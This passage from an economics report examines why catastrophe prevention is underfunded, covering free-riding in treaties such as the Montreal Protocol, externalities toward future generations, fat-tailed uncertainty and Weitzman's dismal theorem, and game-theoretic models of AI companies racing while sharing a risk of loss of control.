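Protecting the ozone layer was a total-effort problem, the type most exposed to free-riding. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) credits the treaty with preventing millions of cases of skin cancer,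 cataracts and other illnesses.

The treaty made staying out less attractive because, once enough countries had signed, members restricted trade with those that had not. This penalty grew as more countries joined, and early members had less reason to fear that others would undercut them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could leave the work to them. According to *Earth stewardship*, the economist William Nordhaus has suggested giving members of a climate agreement trade benefits that outsiders lack.

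The trade penalties were only part of the reason the ozone treaty succeeded. Anomaly notes that CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes, while clean energy was much more expensive than fossil fuels, which helps explain why governments accepted strict terms in the ozone treaty but not the climate treaty. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, some influential countries stood to gain enough from protecting the ozone layer to justify acting alone. They were in the same position as the country with 40 percent of the loss.

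The threat of a shared catastrophe can sometimes make cooperation easier. Barrett (2013) found that treaties can readily coordinate countries if the countries know exactly what level of emissions would trigger a climate catastrophe and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. Each country then knows that its own failure to limit emissions could trigger the catastrophe for everyone. Nobody has identified a comparable threshold for AI or engineered pathogens.

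### How much free-riding between countries explains

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* estimates that a $400 billion package would bring $646 billion in benefits to Americans alone. If that is right, the United States has reason to pay for the whole package without help, so free-riding between countries cannot explain why it has not.

The package could be worth its cost to the United States alone, even though Americans would receive little of the total benefit. Cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives worldwide on average, fewer than 4 percent of them American. A country with so small a share gains from paying alone only if each dollar avoids more than about $28 of loss worldwide. The package would avoid about $44 per dollar if every life is valued at the American figure.

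The result depends on how much Shulman and Thornley assume the package would reduce the risk. If it cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would cost Americans more than it saved them, but each dollar would still avoid about $22 of loss worldwide. Free-riding between countries could then explain why nobody had funded it.

The argument is stronger for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the benefit, $32 billion a year, also counts only American losses. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and they report that its funding for pandemic prevention has grown little since. Posner's asteroid figures also support the argument. The United States had about a twentieth of the world's people, so it faced roughly $600 million of the $12 billion expected loss each year. The benefit to Americans alone would have justified doubling NASA's $4 million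 asteroid budget if the extra money had removed 1 percent of the danger.

Free-riding between countries could still account for part of the shortfall. Some measures are too expensive for any one country. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. A government may also delay a measure it would be willing to fund alone, hoping that another government will pay first. This could explain the donors' behaviour over smallpox, since several rich countries could have paid. The explanation is less convincing when only one country can afford the measure, because that country cannot expect another to pay.

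Shulman and Thornley argue that part of the problem arises within each country. Many people would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who campaigns for it bears much of the cost and gets little of the benefit. In the Giblin Lecture of May 2026, Leigh used the same reasoning to explain why voters have little reason to study these risks. Doing so takes effort, and a single voter has little influence over what governments do about them.

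Free-riding among citizens may plausibly explain weak public pressure, but it does not explain why disaster prevention would be funded less well than other public goods. Governments overcome free-riding through taxes, which raise enormous sums for armies. A fuller explanation would have to cover why some public goods attract organised supporters and others do not.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed statistical data, archives and interviews with elites on climate policy and found the evidence for the free-riding model weak compared with its influence. They argue that climate politics is mainly a conflict over who gains and who loses from a policy. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, point out that this critique relies on attributing two predictions to the free-riding model: that countries will match one another's policies, and that they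 will not act without a formal agreement to limit free-riding.

The ten-country example shows why failed predictions of this kind do not rule out free-riding. The large country acts without an agreement, but it spends less when another country pays and stops before the world has enough protection. Unilateral climate policies are therefore compatible with a serious free-riding problem, although conflict within countries may still be the more important obstacle.

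### People who do not exist yet

Even a world government might spend too little, because many of the people who would benefit have not been born. As Leigh puts it, future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate anyone for protecting them. No market records what they would pay to exist or to live in safety. Their interests affect policy only to the extent that living people care about them.

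Leigh acknowledges that how serious this externality is depends on a dispute in ethics. The total view, as the philosopher Derek Parfit called it, holds that additional happy lives make the world better, so extinction also destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Someone with a strict person-affecting view would see extinction as a terrible harm to the living but not as an externality on the unborn. The externality would remain for disasters with survivors, whose descendants might inherit a poorer or more dangerous world.

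Leaving later generations out of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis makes only a modest difference for a disaster in the next decade, since Shulman and Thornley assign about four-fifths of the benefit to Americans already alive. The omission matters much more for measures that do little for people today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge, a large shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save hardly any of the people now alive, so it has little value in a calculation based on their safety.

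Concern for future people can close some of this gap. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough for extensive refuges. The Department of Justice counted a similar concern for others when it assessed a rule on access to public buildings. It considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do.

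Governments can also borrow to pay for protecting future people, so that later taxpayers cover part of the cost. This partly overcomes the problem that future people cannot offer payment now, but today's officials still have to choose to borrow.

### Capability and defence

Leigh's third externality concerns the direction of innovation. In his model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the capacity to defend against it. Mitigation can lower the probability by slowing the growth of dangerous capability or by building up defensive capacity. Additional mitigation benefits society more than it benefits whoever pays for it, and Leigh attributes underinvestment to this difference.

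In AI, dangerous capability includes more powerful and autonomous models, better hacking and faster AI-assisted research. Defence includes alignment research, which aims to make systems do what people intend, along with testing, monitoring and institutions willing to delay a release. In biology, cheaper DNA synthesis and easier pathogen design add to dangerous capability, while rapid diagnostics, adaptable vaccines and secure laboratories add to defence. Leigh argues that companies and states have strong reasons to build dangerous capability, because it brings profit or strategic advantage, but weaker reasons to build defence, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations.

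Suppose a company can spend $1 million on either a more capable system or a safety method. The system would bring in $1.5 million in revenue but add $2 million to other people's expected losses. The safety method would prevent $5 million in expected losses, but only $300,000 of that would fall on the company. The company would therefore make a $500,000 profit on the system and lose $700,000 on the safety method. If the system's revenue reflects its full value to users, society as a whole would lose $1.5 million from the system and gain $4 million from the safety method.

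The company in the example ignores the harm its system might do to others, and it cannot charge everyone who benefits from its safety method. Liability for the harm would address the first problem but would not pay the company for protecting its rivals' customers. Competition between AI companies can make both problems worse.

The result depends on the assumption about users. Inventors usually capture only part of the value of their inventions, a standard argument for subsidising all kinds of research. If the more capable system were worth another $3 million to its users beyond what they paid, society would gain $1.5 million from it, despite the added danger. Leigh's argument therefore holds only if the danger from additional capability exceeds the benefits that developers fail to capture, or if the benefits of defence spill over more than those of capability. The lecture gives reasons to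 expect a bias towards capability but does not measure it.

Companies also keep some of the returns from safety, because customers will pay for a system that follows instructions and protects their data. The shortfall should therefore be greatest in work to prevent harm to people who are neither customers nor owners. A company might invest heavily in making a product reliable and very little in preventing people from using it to design a pathogen.

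Capability and defence are also hard to separate. Leigh notes that better biological modelling can help with both vaccines and pathogens, and that faster DNA synthesis can help both medical researchers and people who want to cause harm. He also cites a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which technological development can raise risk directly while providing more resources and tools for protection. A subsidy for defence may therefore also increase dangerous capability, and its value depends on which it increases more.

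## Fat-tailed uncertainty and the value of avoiding the worst outcomes

Free-riding and externalities can keep spending below what prevention is worth. Research on the economics of climate change adds a separate argument that prevention may be worth far more than ordinary cost-benefit estimates suggest. The estimates for asteroids and AI used a single loss and a single probability for each disaster. For many hazards the size of the loss is also uncertain, and the value of prevention can then depend on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows.

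### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, probability falls at least exponentially as outcomes grow, so each equal step outward divides it by the same factor or a larger one. In a fat tail, probability falls more slowly, typically as a power of the outcome, so each doubling of an already large outcome divides its probability by roughly the same factor.

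*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two probability distributions for global warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C of warming.

| Warming of at least | Probability with a thin tail (exponential) | Probability with a fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
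| 15°C | 0.055% | 2.5% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Warming of 20°C is about 150 times less likely than warming of 10°C under the thin-tailed distribution, but only 2.4 times less likely under the fat-tailed one. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution is right.

Some hazards have a long enough record to test for fat tails. *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey by Conte and Kelly (2021), discusses the damage from US hurricanes. The best-fitting normal distribution, or bell curve, puts only 1 percent of storms above $31.1 billion in damage, but 3 of the 71 most recent storms up to 2017 exceeded that. Although the physical intensity of hurricanes appears to have a thin tail, the damage has a fat one, probably because it depends on how many people live in the storm's path, and a few cities are far larger than the rest.

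### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that when people have to learn the scale of a hazard from limited experience, their uncertainty has fat tails, which can make protection almost infinitely valuable. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

The derivation starts from a common assumption about wellbeing. A person who consumes C has utility

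U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

where η measures aversion to risk. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because rich and poor people feel the same way about gambling a given percentage of what they consume. Marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, is C^(−η). With η = 2, a typical choice, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has only 1 percent of it left.

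Now set today's consumption to 1 and let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, after any damage from the hazard. Future marginal utility is then e^(−ηY), which rises exponentially as Y falls. The amount that people today would give up for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is

E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where E means the average over all possible futures and β discounts the future. If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the average is finite:

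E[M] = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

In practice, nobody knows s. Weitzman supposed that people estimate it from n past observations and a vague prior belief, whose strength he called k. They can't rule out that the true spread is much wider than their estimate, so their forecast is a blend of many normal curves, a few of them very wide. The blend is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal curve in the middle but has fat tails. For large falls in consumption, its density is roughly proportional to

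|Y|^(−(n+k))

More data makes the tail thinner, but for any finite n it still falls only as a power. The average therefore adds up terms proportional to

e^(η|Y|) × |Y|^(−(n+k))

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so these terms increase without limit and E[M] is infinite. Weitzman's proof also covers other starting distributions and any utility function in which relative risk aversion stays above zero.

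The product may not start growing until |Y| is very large. If n + k is 20 and η is 2, it shrinks until |Y| reaches 10, when consumption is about 1/22,000 of today's level. The infinity comes from even lower levels of consumption, at which everyone would have starved.

### A floor under consumption

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He tied it to the value of a statistical life. Let λ be that value as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. If death has a utility of zero and life has a utility of U(C) − U(D), people's willingness to trade consumption for safety determines the floor:

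D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

With η = 2, this simplifies to D = 1/(1 + λ). Studies of ordinary risks suggest that λ is around 100, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman thought λ should be much higher when the survival of civilisation is at stake. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1 percent. In the formal version of the theorem, E[M] increases without limit as λ does.

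The floor removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on λ. Weitzman considered a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. By his formula, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk if λ is 1,000, and 33 percent if λ is 100. People's choices about ordinary dangers do not show which value is right for civilisation. Weitzman wanted economists to admit that their estimates for such hazards could be extremely inaccurate, and to put more research into the worst cases. He did not recommend spending nearly all of society's income on prevention.

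The 83 percent figure does not require a fat tail, because it is calculated from a single known probability. Jones's estimates for AI do not rely on the theorem either. Extinction has a definite death toll, so the main uncertainties are how likely it is and how much people value survival. Fat tails matter more when the damage from a hazard could range from modest to total.

### The conditions the theorem needs

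Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the infinite result holds only under special conditions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Nordhaus's example, this assumption implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a strike, even 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies tolerate a tiny risk of ruin when removing it would be enormously expensive. Nordhaus therefore suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

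The tail also has to be fat enough for the degree of risk aversion, η. Nordhaus supposed that the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k near zero, where k now measures how thin the tail is. Average utility is then finite whenever k + 2 is greater than η. For example, it is finite if k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but not if k is 1 and η is 3.5. Weitzman avoided this restriction by putting the fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total losses much more likely.

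Scientists also know more than Weitzman's model assumes, since they have physics as well as past observations. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. Past warming also released carbon dioxide, so the correlation between the two overstates the gas's effect and therefore gives an upper limit. A firm limit rules out the infinite result.

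Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman's figures for the tail. Weitzman had taken 22 studies of how much the climate would warm, found the amount of warming that each gave a 5 percent chance of being exceeded, and averaged these amounts. If the studies contain independent evidence, this method exaggerates the danger, because combining them gives a more precise estimate than a typical study does.

To check this against history, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were fairly common, especially in poor countries, but the tail was too thin to produce the infinite result unless risk aversion was about 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally find. This is weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because each of those countries could still trade with, or get help from, a world that had not collapsed.

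Nordhaus's objection that matters most for budgets is that Weitzman's model contains no policy. E[M] is the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, but few real measures can guarantee future consumption. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the possibility of such a strike should not affect spending on asteroid defence.

Later models support this point. According to Conte and Kelly, Millner found that a small cut in emissions is enough if cuts are very effective at reducing the probability of extreme outcomes, but that willingness to pay can become infinite if they are ineffective. In Kelly and Tan's model, a planner learns enough from rising temperatures within a few decades to correct the policy. Weitzman had noted that climate change leaves more time for such corrections than a biotechnology disaster might.

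### Thin tails can also justify large spending

Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but capped marginal utility. In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth (1 + T)², until it reaches the cap. The table applies his formulas to the two distributions above. A higher figure means protection is worth more.

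| Marginal utility stops rising when consumption has fallen by | Average marginal utility, thin tail | Average marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |

In the top row, protection is worth more with the thin tail because that distribution gives a higher probability to warming of 2 or 3°C, and the limit keeps the most extreme outcomes from outweighing this. Pindyck concluded that whether a tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine how much to spend. A thin-tailed risk can justify a costly policy if a catastrophe is reasonably likely and the policy would prevent much of the harm.

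The lower rows support Weitzman. The thin-tailed result settles at 13, so the exact limit on losses hardly matters. But the fat-tailed result grows almost fivefold when the limit moves from a 99 percent loss to a 99.9 percent loss, the floors implied by λ = 100 and λ = 1,000.

Thin-tailed uncertainty can also justify modest spending. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2009) fitted thin-tailed distributions to existing studies of warming and its economic effects, and estimated that society would generally be willing to pay less than 2 percent of consumption to limit warming.

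Conte and Kelly review several later attempts to set realistic limits:

- Newbold and Daigneault put a floor under consumption. With the floor at 0.5 percent of today's level, it was worth paying 10 percent of consumption a year to prevent all warming. With the floor at one ten-millionth, it was worth paying 99 percent.
- Costello and colleagues put a ceiling on temperature. Willingness to pay stayed between 3 and 5 percent of consumption for any ceiling from 20 to 50°C, but they assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20 percent of GDP.
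- Millner used a utility function that stays finite even at zero consumption. The results were stable when one of its parameters was above 1. Some empirical estimates of that parameter are far above 1, but others are negative.

Conte and Kelly add that a large but finite willingness to pay may lead to the same decision as an infinite one. In a leading climate model, eliminating carbon emissions would cost 7.4 percent of world GDP, so a willingness to pay 10 percent is enough to justify it.

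### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman responded in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), part of a journal symposium that also included Nordhaus and Pindyck. He was no longer much concerned with defending his particular mathematics, which he called somewhat arbitrary. He also agreed that a fat tail for temperature is not enough. The important tail is that of the total harm to welfare, which depends on temperature, damage, risk aversion and discounting.

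He mainly criticized the way economists estimated damage. A widely used formula implied that 10°C of warming would reduce world output by 19 percent. If the economy otherwise grew by 2 percent a year for two centuries, this loss would leave output at 44 times today's level instead of 55 times, the same as if growth had been 1.9 percent a year. If extreme warming does so little damage, even a fat tail makes little difference.

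Weitzman thought that 10°C of warming would threaten civilisation. He cited a study in which warming of 11 to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population to lethal heat at least once a year. In his own example, doubling carbon dioxide had a 1.4 percent chance of causing at least 10°C of warming if the probability distribution had a fat tail, and less than a 1 in a million chance if it had a thin one. He admitted that such calculations were little more than speculation, but argued that an analyst's casual choice of distribution could decide the result.

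In his 2009 paper, Weitzman had already answered the proposal to put a limit on utility. A limit changes the calculated value of prevention from infinite to large but finite, and how large depends on where the analyst sets the limit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a limit solves the problem, though it doesn't show that the true value of prevention is high.

*High Impact, Low Probability* (Dietz, 2011) tested the argument by putting fat-tailed distributions for warming and economic costs into a climate-economy model. Welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, but the rate at which people discount the future could still matter under plausible assumptions, so the tails did not always dominate.

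### Several catastrophes at once

This kind of analysis could also apply to dangers other than climate change. Weitzman's list of comparable dangers included pandemics, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". Pindyck imagined twelve catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much to avoid all twelve would take 120 percent of GDP.

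A simplified example shows why Martin and Pindyck concluded that it may be best not to avert every catastrophe. Suppose a society with an income of 100 faces three equal threats. It would pay 14 percent of its income to remove any one of them if the others did not exist. Removing each one costs 10 percent, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

With η = 2, a fall in income reduces wellbeing more when people are poorer. The table measures wellbeing in units chosen so that the benefit of removing each threat is 163.

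| Project | Income before and after | Wellbeing lost through the cost | Wellbeing gained | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one threat | 100 to 90 | 111 | 163 | Yes |
| Remove another | 90 to 80 | 139 | 163 | Yes |
| Remove the last | 80 to 70 | 179 | 163 | No |

The society should remove two threats and live with the third. Since the threats are identical, it does not matter which one remains.

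The example leaves out an opposite effect. If other catastrophes are likely to make people poorer, each unit of consumption saved from this one is worth more. Conte and Kelly report that, when risk aversion is above 1, a second possible catastrophe therefore raises willingness to pay to avoid the first. But the money to avert the others still has to come out of the same income. In Martin and Pindyck's calibration, society should avert five of seven catastrophes.

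The problem arises only when the projects cost enough to make society noticeably poorer. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cost about $40 billion a year, or little more than a tenth of 1 percent of US GDP. Spending that much barely changes how much an extra dollar is worth to people, so Martin and Pindyck's result is not a reason to reject the package. The result matters much more for Jones's average estimate of 8 percent of GDP for AI alone.

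### Do analysts cut off the tail?

The dismal theorem is about how much prevention is worth, so it cannot by itself explain why spending is low. It could help explain low spending if governments relied on analysts who cut off or ignored the tail of the distribution.

Weitzman (2009), in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, found that most climate economists' models at the time treated central forecasts of damage as certain and then varied a few assumptions. The few that included uncertainty formally used thin-tailed distributions, often with an arbitrary cutoff. Weitzman noted that this cutoff was often implicit, because the modeller allowed only a limited set of possible outcomes.

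Random sampling can have a similar effect. Many analysts run a model repeatedly with randomly chosen inputs. If they run it 1,000 times, they have a 99 percent chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Weitzman recommended deliberately sampling more of the worst cases.

The clearest example in an official document is in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Weitzman noticed that one set of curves in the report showed zero probability of warming above 10°C, although some of the original studies went higher. For one study, the report's table gave no finite value for the warming that had a 5 percent chance of being exceeded, while the curve cut off at 10°C put that value at 8.2°C.

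A cutoff can be reasonable. Nordhaus argued for one near 12°C because he thought the ice-core evidence supported it. A cutoff understates the value of prevention only if the outcomes beyond it are possible and prevention could make them less likely.

This evidence concerns climate research and does not show how budget offices treat extreme outcomes. Weitzman cited work by the legal scholar Matthew Adler on the problems with ignoring risks below a minimum probability in ordinary regulation, which suggests that the practice extends beyond climate models. But even where officials ignore extreme outcomes, this can hold spending down only if cost-benefit analysis influences the budget.

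## Models of AI companies that compete while sharing a risk

Private companies decide how fast AI develops and how much of their computing power to use for making it safe. Budget offices have little say over the pace. A company that slows down bears the full commercial cost, because rivals may take its customers, while everyone, including those rivals, shares the reduction in danger. This is an externality like the ones described earlier, combined with competition for customers.

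People inside the companies describe this pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom", although he had hoped that companies would compete on safety instead. Such statements are evidence of what insiders believe, but they do not measure how strong the pressure is.

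Economists have used models to study how AI companies behave when they compete while sharing a risk. An early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, shows how the value of being first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Each developer in the model makes one decision and cannot respond to what its rivals do later.

### Gan's model of the race

The economist Li Gan has made the most detailed attempt to quantify the pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

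At full speed, each company uses 50 percent of its computing power, or compute, for capability research, which produces stronger models, 5 percent for safety research, and 45 percent for serving customers. Compute doubles every six months, so a company that cuts back on research now will have more compute for the later stages. Halving the research share lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

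The danger at any moment is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where λ is the monthly rate at which a catastrophic loss of control occurs. The danger from using models at the current level of capability is h. The danger from training stronger ones is k × v, which grows with the speed of progress, v. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower company therefore reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the models it already has. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger.

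A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, each keeps an ordinary business, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early raises a company's chance of winning the prize, from one in three when all three arrive together to 55 percent when it arrives a year before both rivals.

The table compares the race with what would happen without its causes. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to that row's research share.

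| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
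| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that would maximise the three companies' combined value. It leaves out everyone else's losses in a catastrophe and what customers would lose by waiting for better models. The 69 months therefore reflects the pace the companies would choose if they could bind one another to it, and the best pace for society could be slower or faster.

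### Three reasons to race

Suppose one of the three racing companies considers arriving a month later. The delay would reduce its expected value by about 2.75 percent: 0.25 percent because it would receive its money later, and 2.5 percent because it would be less likely to win the prize. The lower risk of catastrophe would raise its expected value by the same 2.75 percent, so it has no reason to slow down. But each of its two rivals would gain 2.75 percent from the lower risk and 1.25 percent from better odds of winning, for a total of 4 percent.

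Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the amount of danger that a month's delay by all the companies would have to remove before a racing company would delay by a month itself. One company slowing alone removes only a third as much danger as all three slowing together, so the hurdle is three times the private cost, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, the companies arrive together and one of them still wins the prize, so the hurdle is only the 0.25 percent for discounting.

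Of the 8.3 percent, Gan attributes 0.25 to discounting, 0.5 to the hazard externality (each company ignores the danger it creates for the other two) and 7.5 to the contest for the prize. But the incentive to hurry that the prize creates accounts for only 2.5 percent a month by itself. It triples to 7.5 because each company counts only a third of the danger, so the other 5 points require both the contest and the externality.

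For the same reason, the contest's share of the extra risk depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, which leaves the contest accounting for only 39 percent. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. In a second case, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's share is 69 percent if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality accounts for more of the extra risk on average.

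### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group called its proposals tentative in its post, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The assumed effect of safety research also rests on the group's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

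Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth, so Gan chose the value that makes the three companies put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, the share assumed at the outset. The contest's part of the hurdle is the part that discounting and the externality don't explain, so it would include the effect of any other reason for racing. For example, Gan's companies discount the future at 3 percent a year, but if their investors wanted 12 percent, discounting and the externality would together explain about 3 points of the hurdle instead of 0.75, leaving 5.3 for the contest.

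There is independent evidence that the prize is large. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years, and the leading companies must outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. But this does not show how much of the prize depends on arriving a few months earlier.

A company that thinks the danger is small will race even without competitors. In Gan's model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality are enough to push research above half of compute. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, 5 to 10 percent, are below that level. Gan notes that the probability used in the model should be higher than these estimates because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. Even so, companies act on their own beliefs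 about the danger, and the model assumes that those beliefs match the scenario.

The model fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute, so it explains speed better than safety spending. If a company could change that share, it would move compute from customers to safety, because serving customers earns it nothing in the model.

Gan estimates that if safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge each month during a race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent with the research share unchanged. But the companies would respond by racing harder, so it would fall only to 66 percent. In the cases Gan tried, this response cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the gain. An estimate of a safety programme's benefit that assumes today's pace of development could therefore be too high.

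### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, a choice that Gan leaves out. The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the danger rises. This explains low safety spending without assuming that anyone is careless or misinformed.

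With enough competitors, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so the company may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the outcome safer when there are few competitors.

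The three economists expect that if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals will slow down too. In Gan's model, when there are three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times each company's ordinary business. If it is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, and rivals don't change their speed.

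A drastic slowdown has more effect. If one company cut its research to 0.06 percent of compute, its rivals would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what would result if every company had to make the same cut. Gan's figures imply that the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted, so most of the benefit comes from the company's own cut.

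### When rivals can hold back

In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any time. Disaster is possible only while the leading company's capability is above a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions and rises at a steady rate. A company holds back, or "paces", by advancing no faster than the threshold.

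Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's profit by 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies hold back, each gives up about 5 percentage points of yearly profit growth. A company that holds back while its rival keeps racing gives up about 15. If the yearly risk of disaster above the threshold is constant, these two costs determine the outcome:

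- Below 5 percent, the companies race, because the danger is too small to justify the lost growth.
- Between 5 and 15 percent, they may either race or hold back. Both would be better off holding back, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down.
- Above 15 percent, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome, since a company would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never did.

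Companies in the middle range can sustain restraint by threatening to race if the other cheats, but the threat works only if they discover cheating quickly. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a company that cheats can build a larger lead the longer it hides a model. Restraint also fails if capability is already far above the threshold, because companies would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

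In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough danger stops the race, whereas Gan's companies race towards a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. This is partly because Gan set the value of a head start high enough to produce a race at that level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the companies spend on it, so their model cannot show whether the companies spend too little. It does suggest that companies could all hold back without a government making them, if they agree that the danger is serious and can see what their rivals are building.

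### Where the compute for safety should come from

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a regulator that wants more safety research with the smallest loss of services to customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their services immediately but doesn't change the pace of development. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when the takeoff period ends.

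Which source involves the smaller loss depends mainly on how much of that compute customers could use. In the main case, the regulator should take compute from customers if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of the total after the period ends, and from capability research if they would receive less. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that taking compute from capability research would involve the smaller loss for such a company, even if customers could use everything it freed. This assumes that most of the 73 percent is capability research, although the figure also covers safety work and other internal uses.

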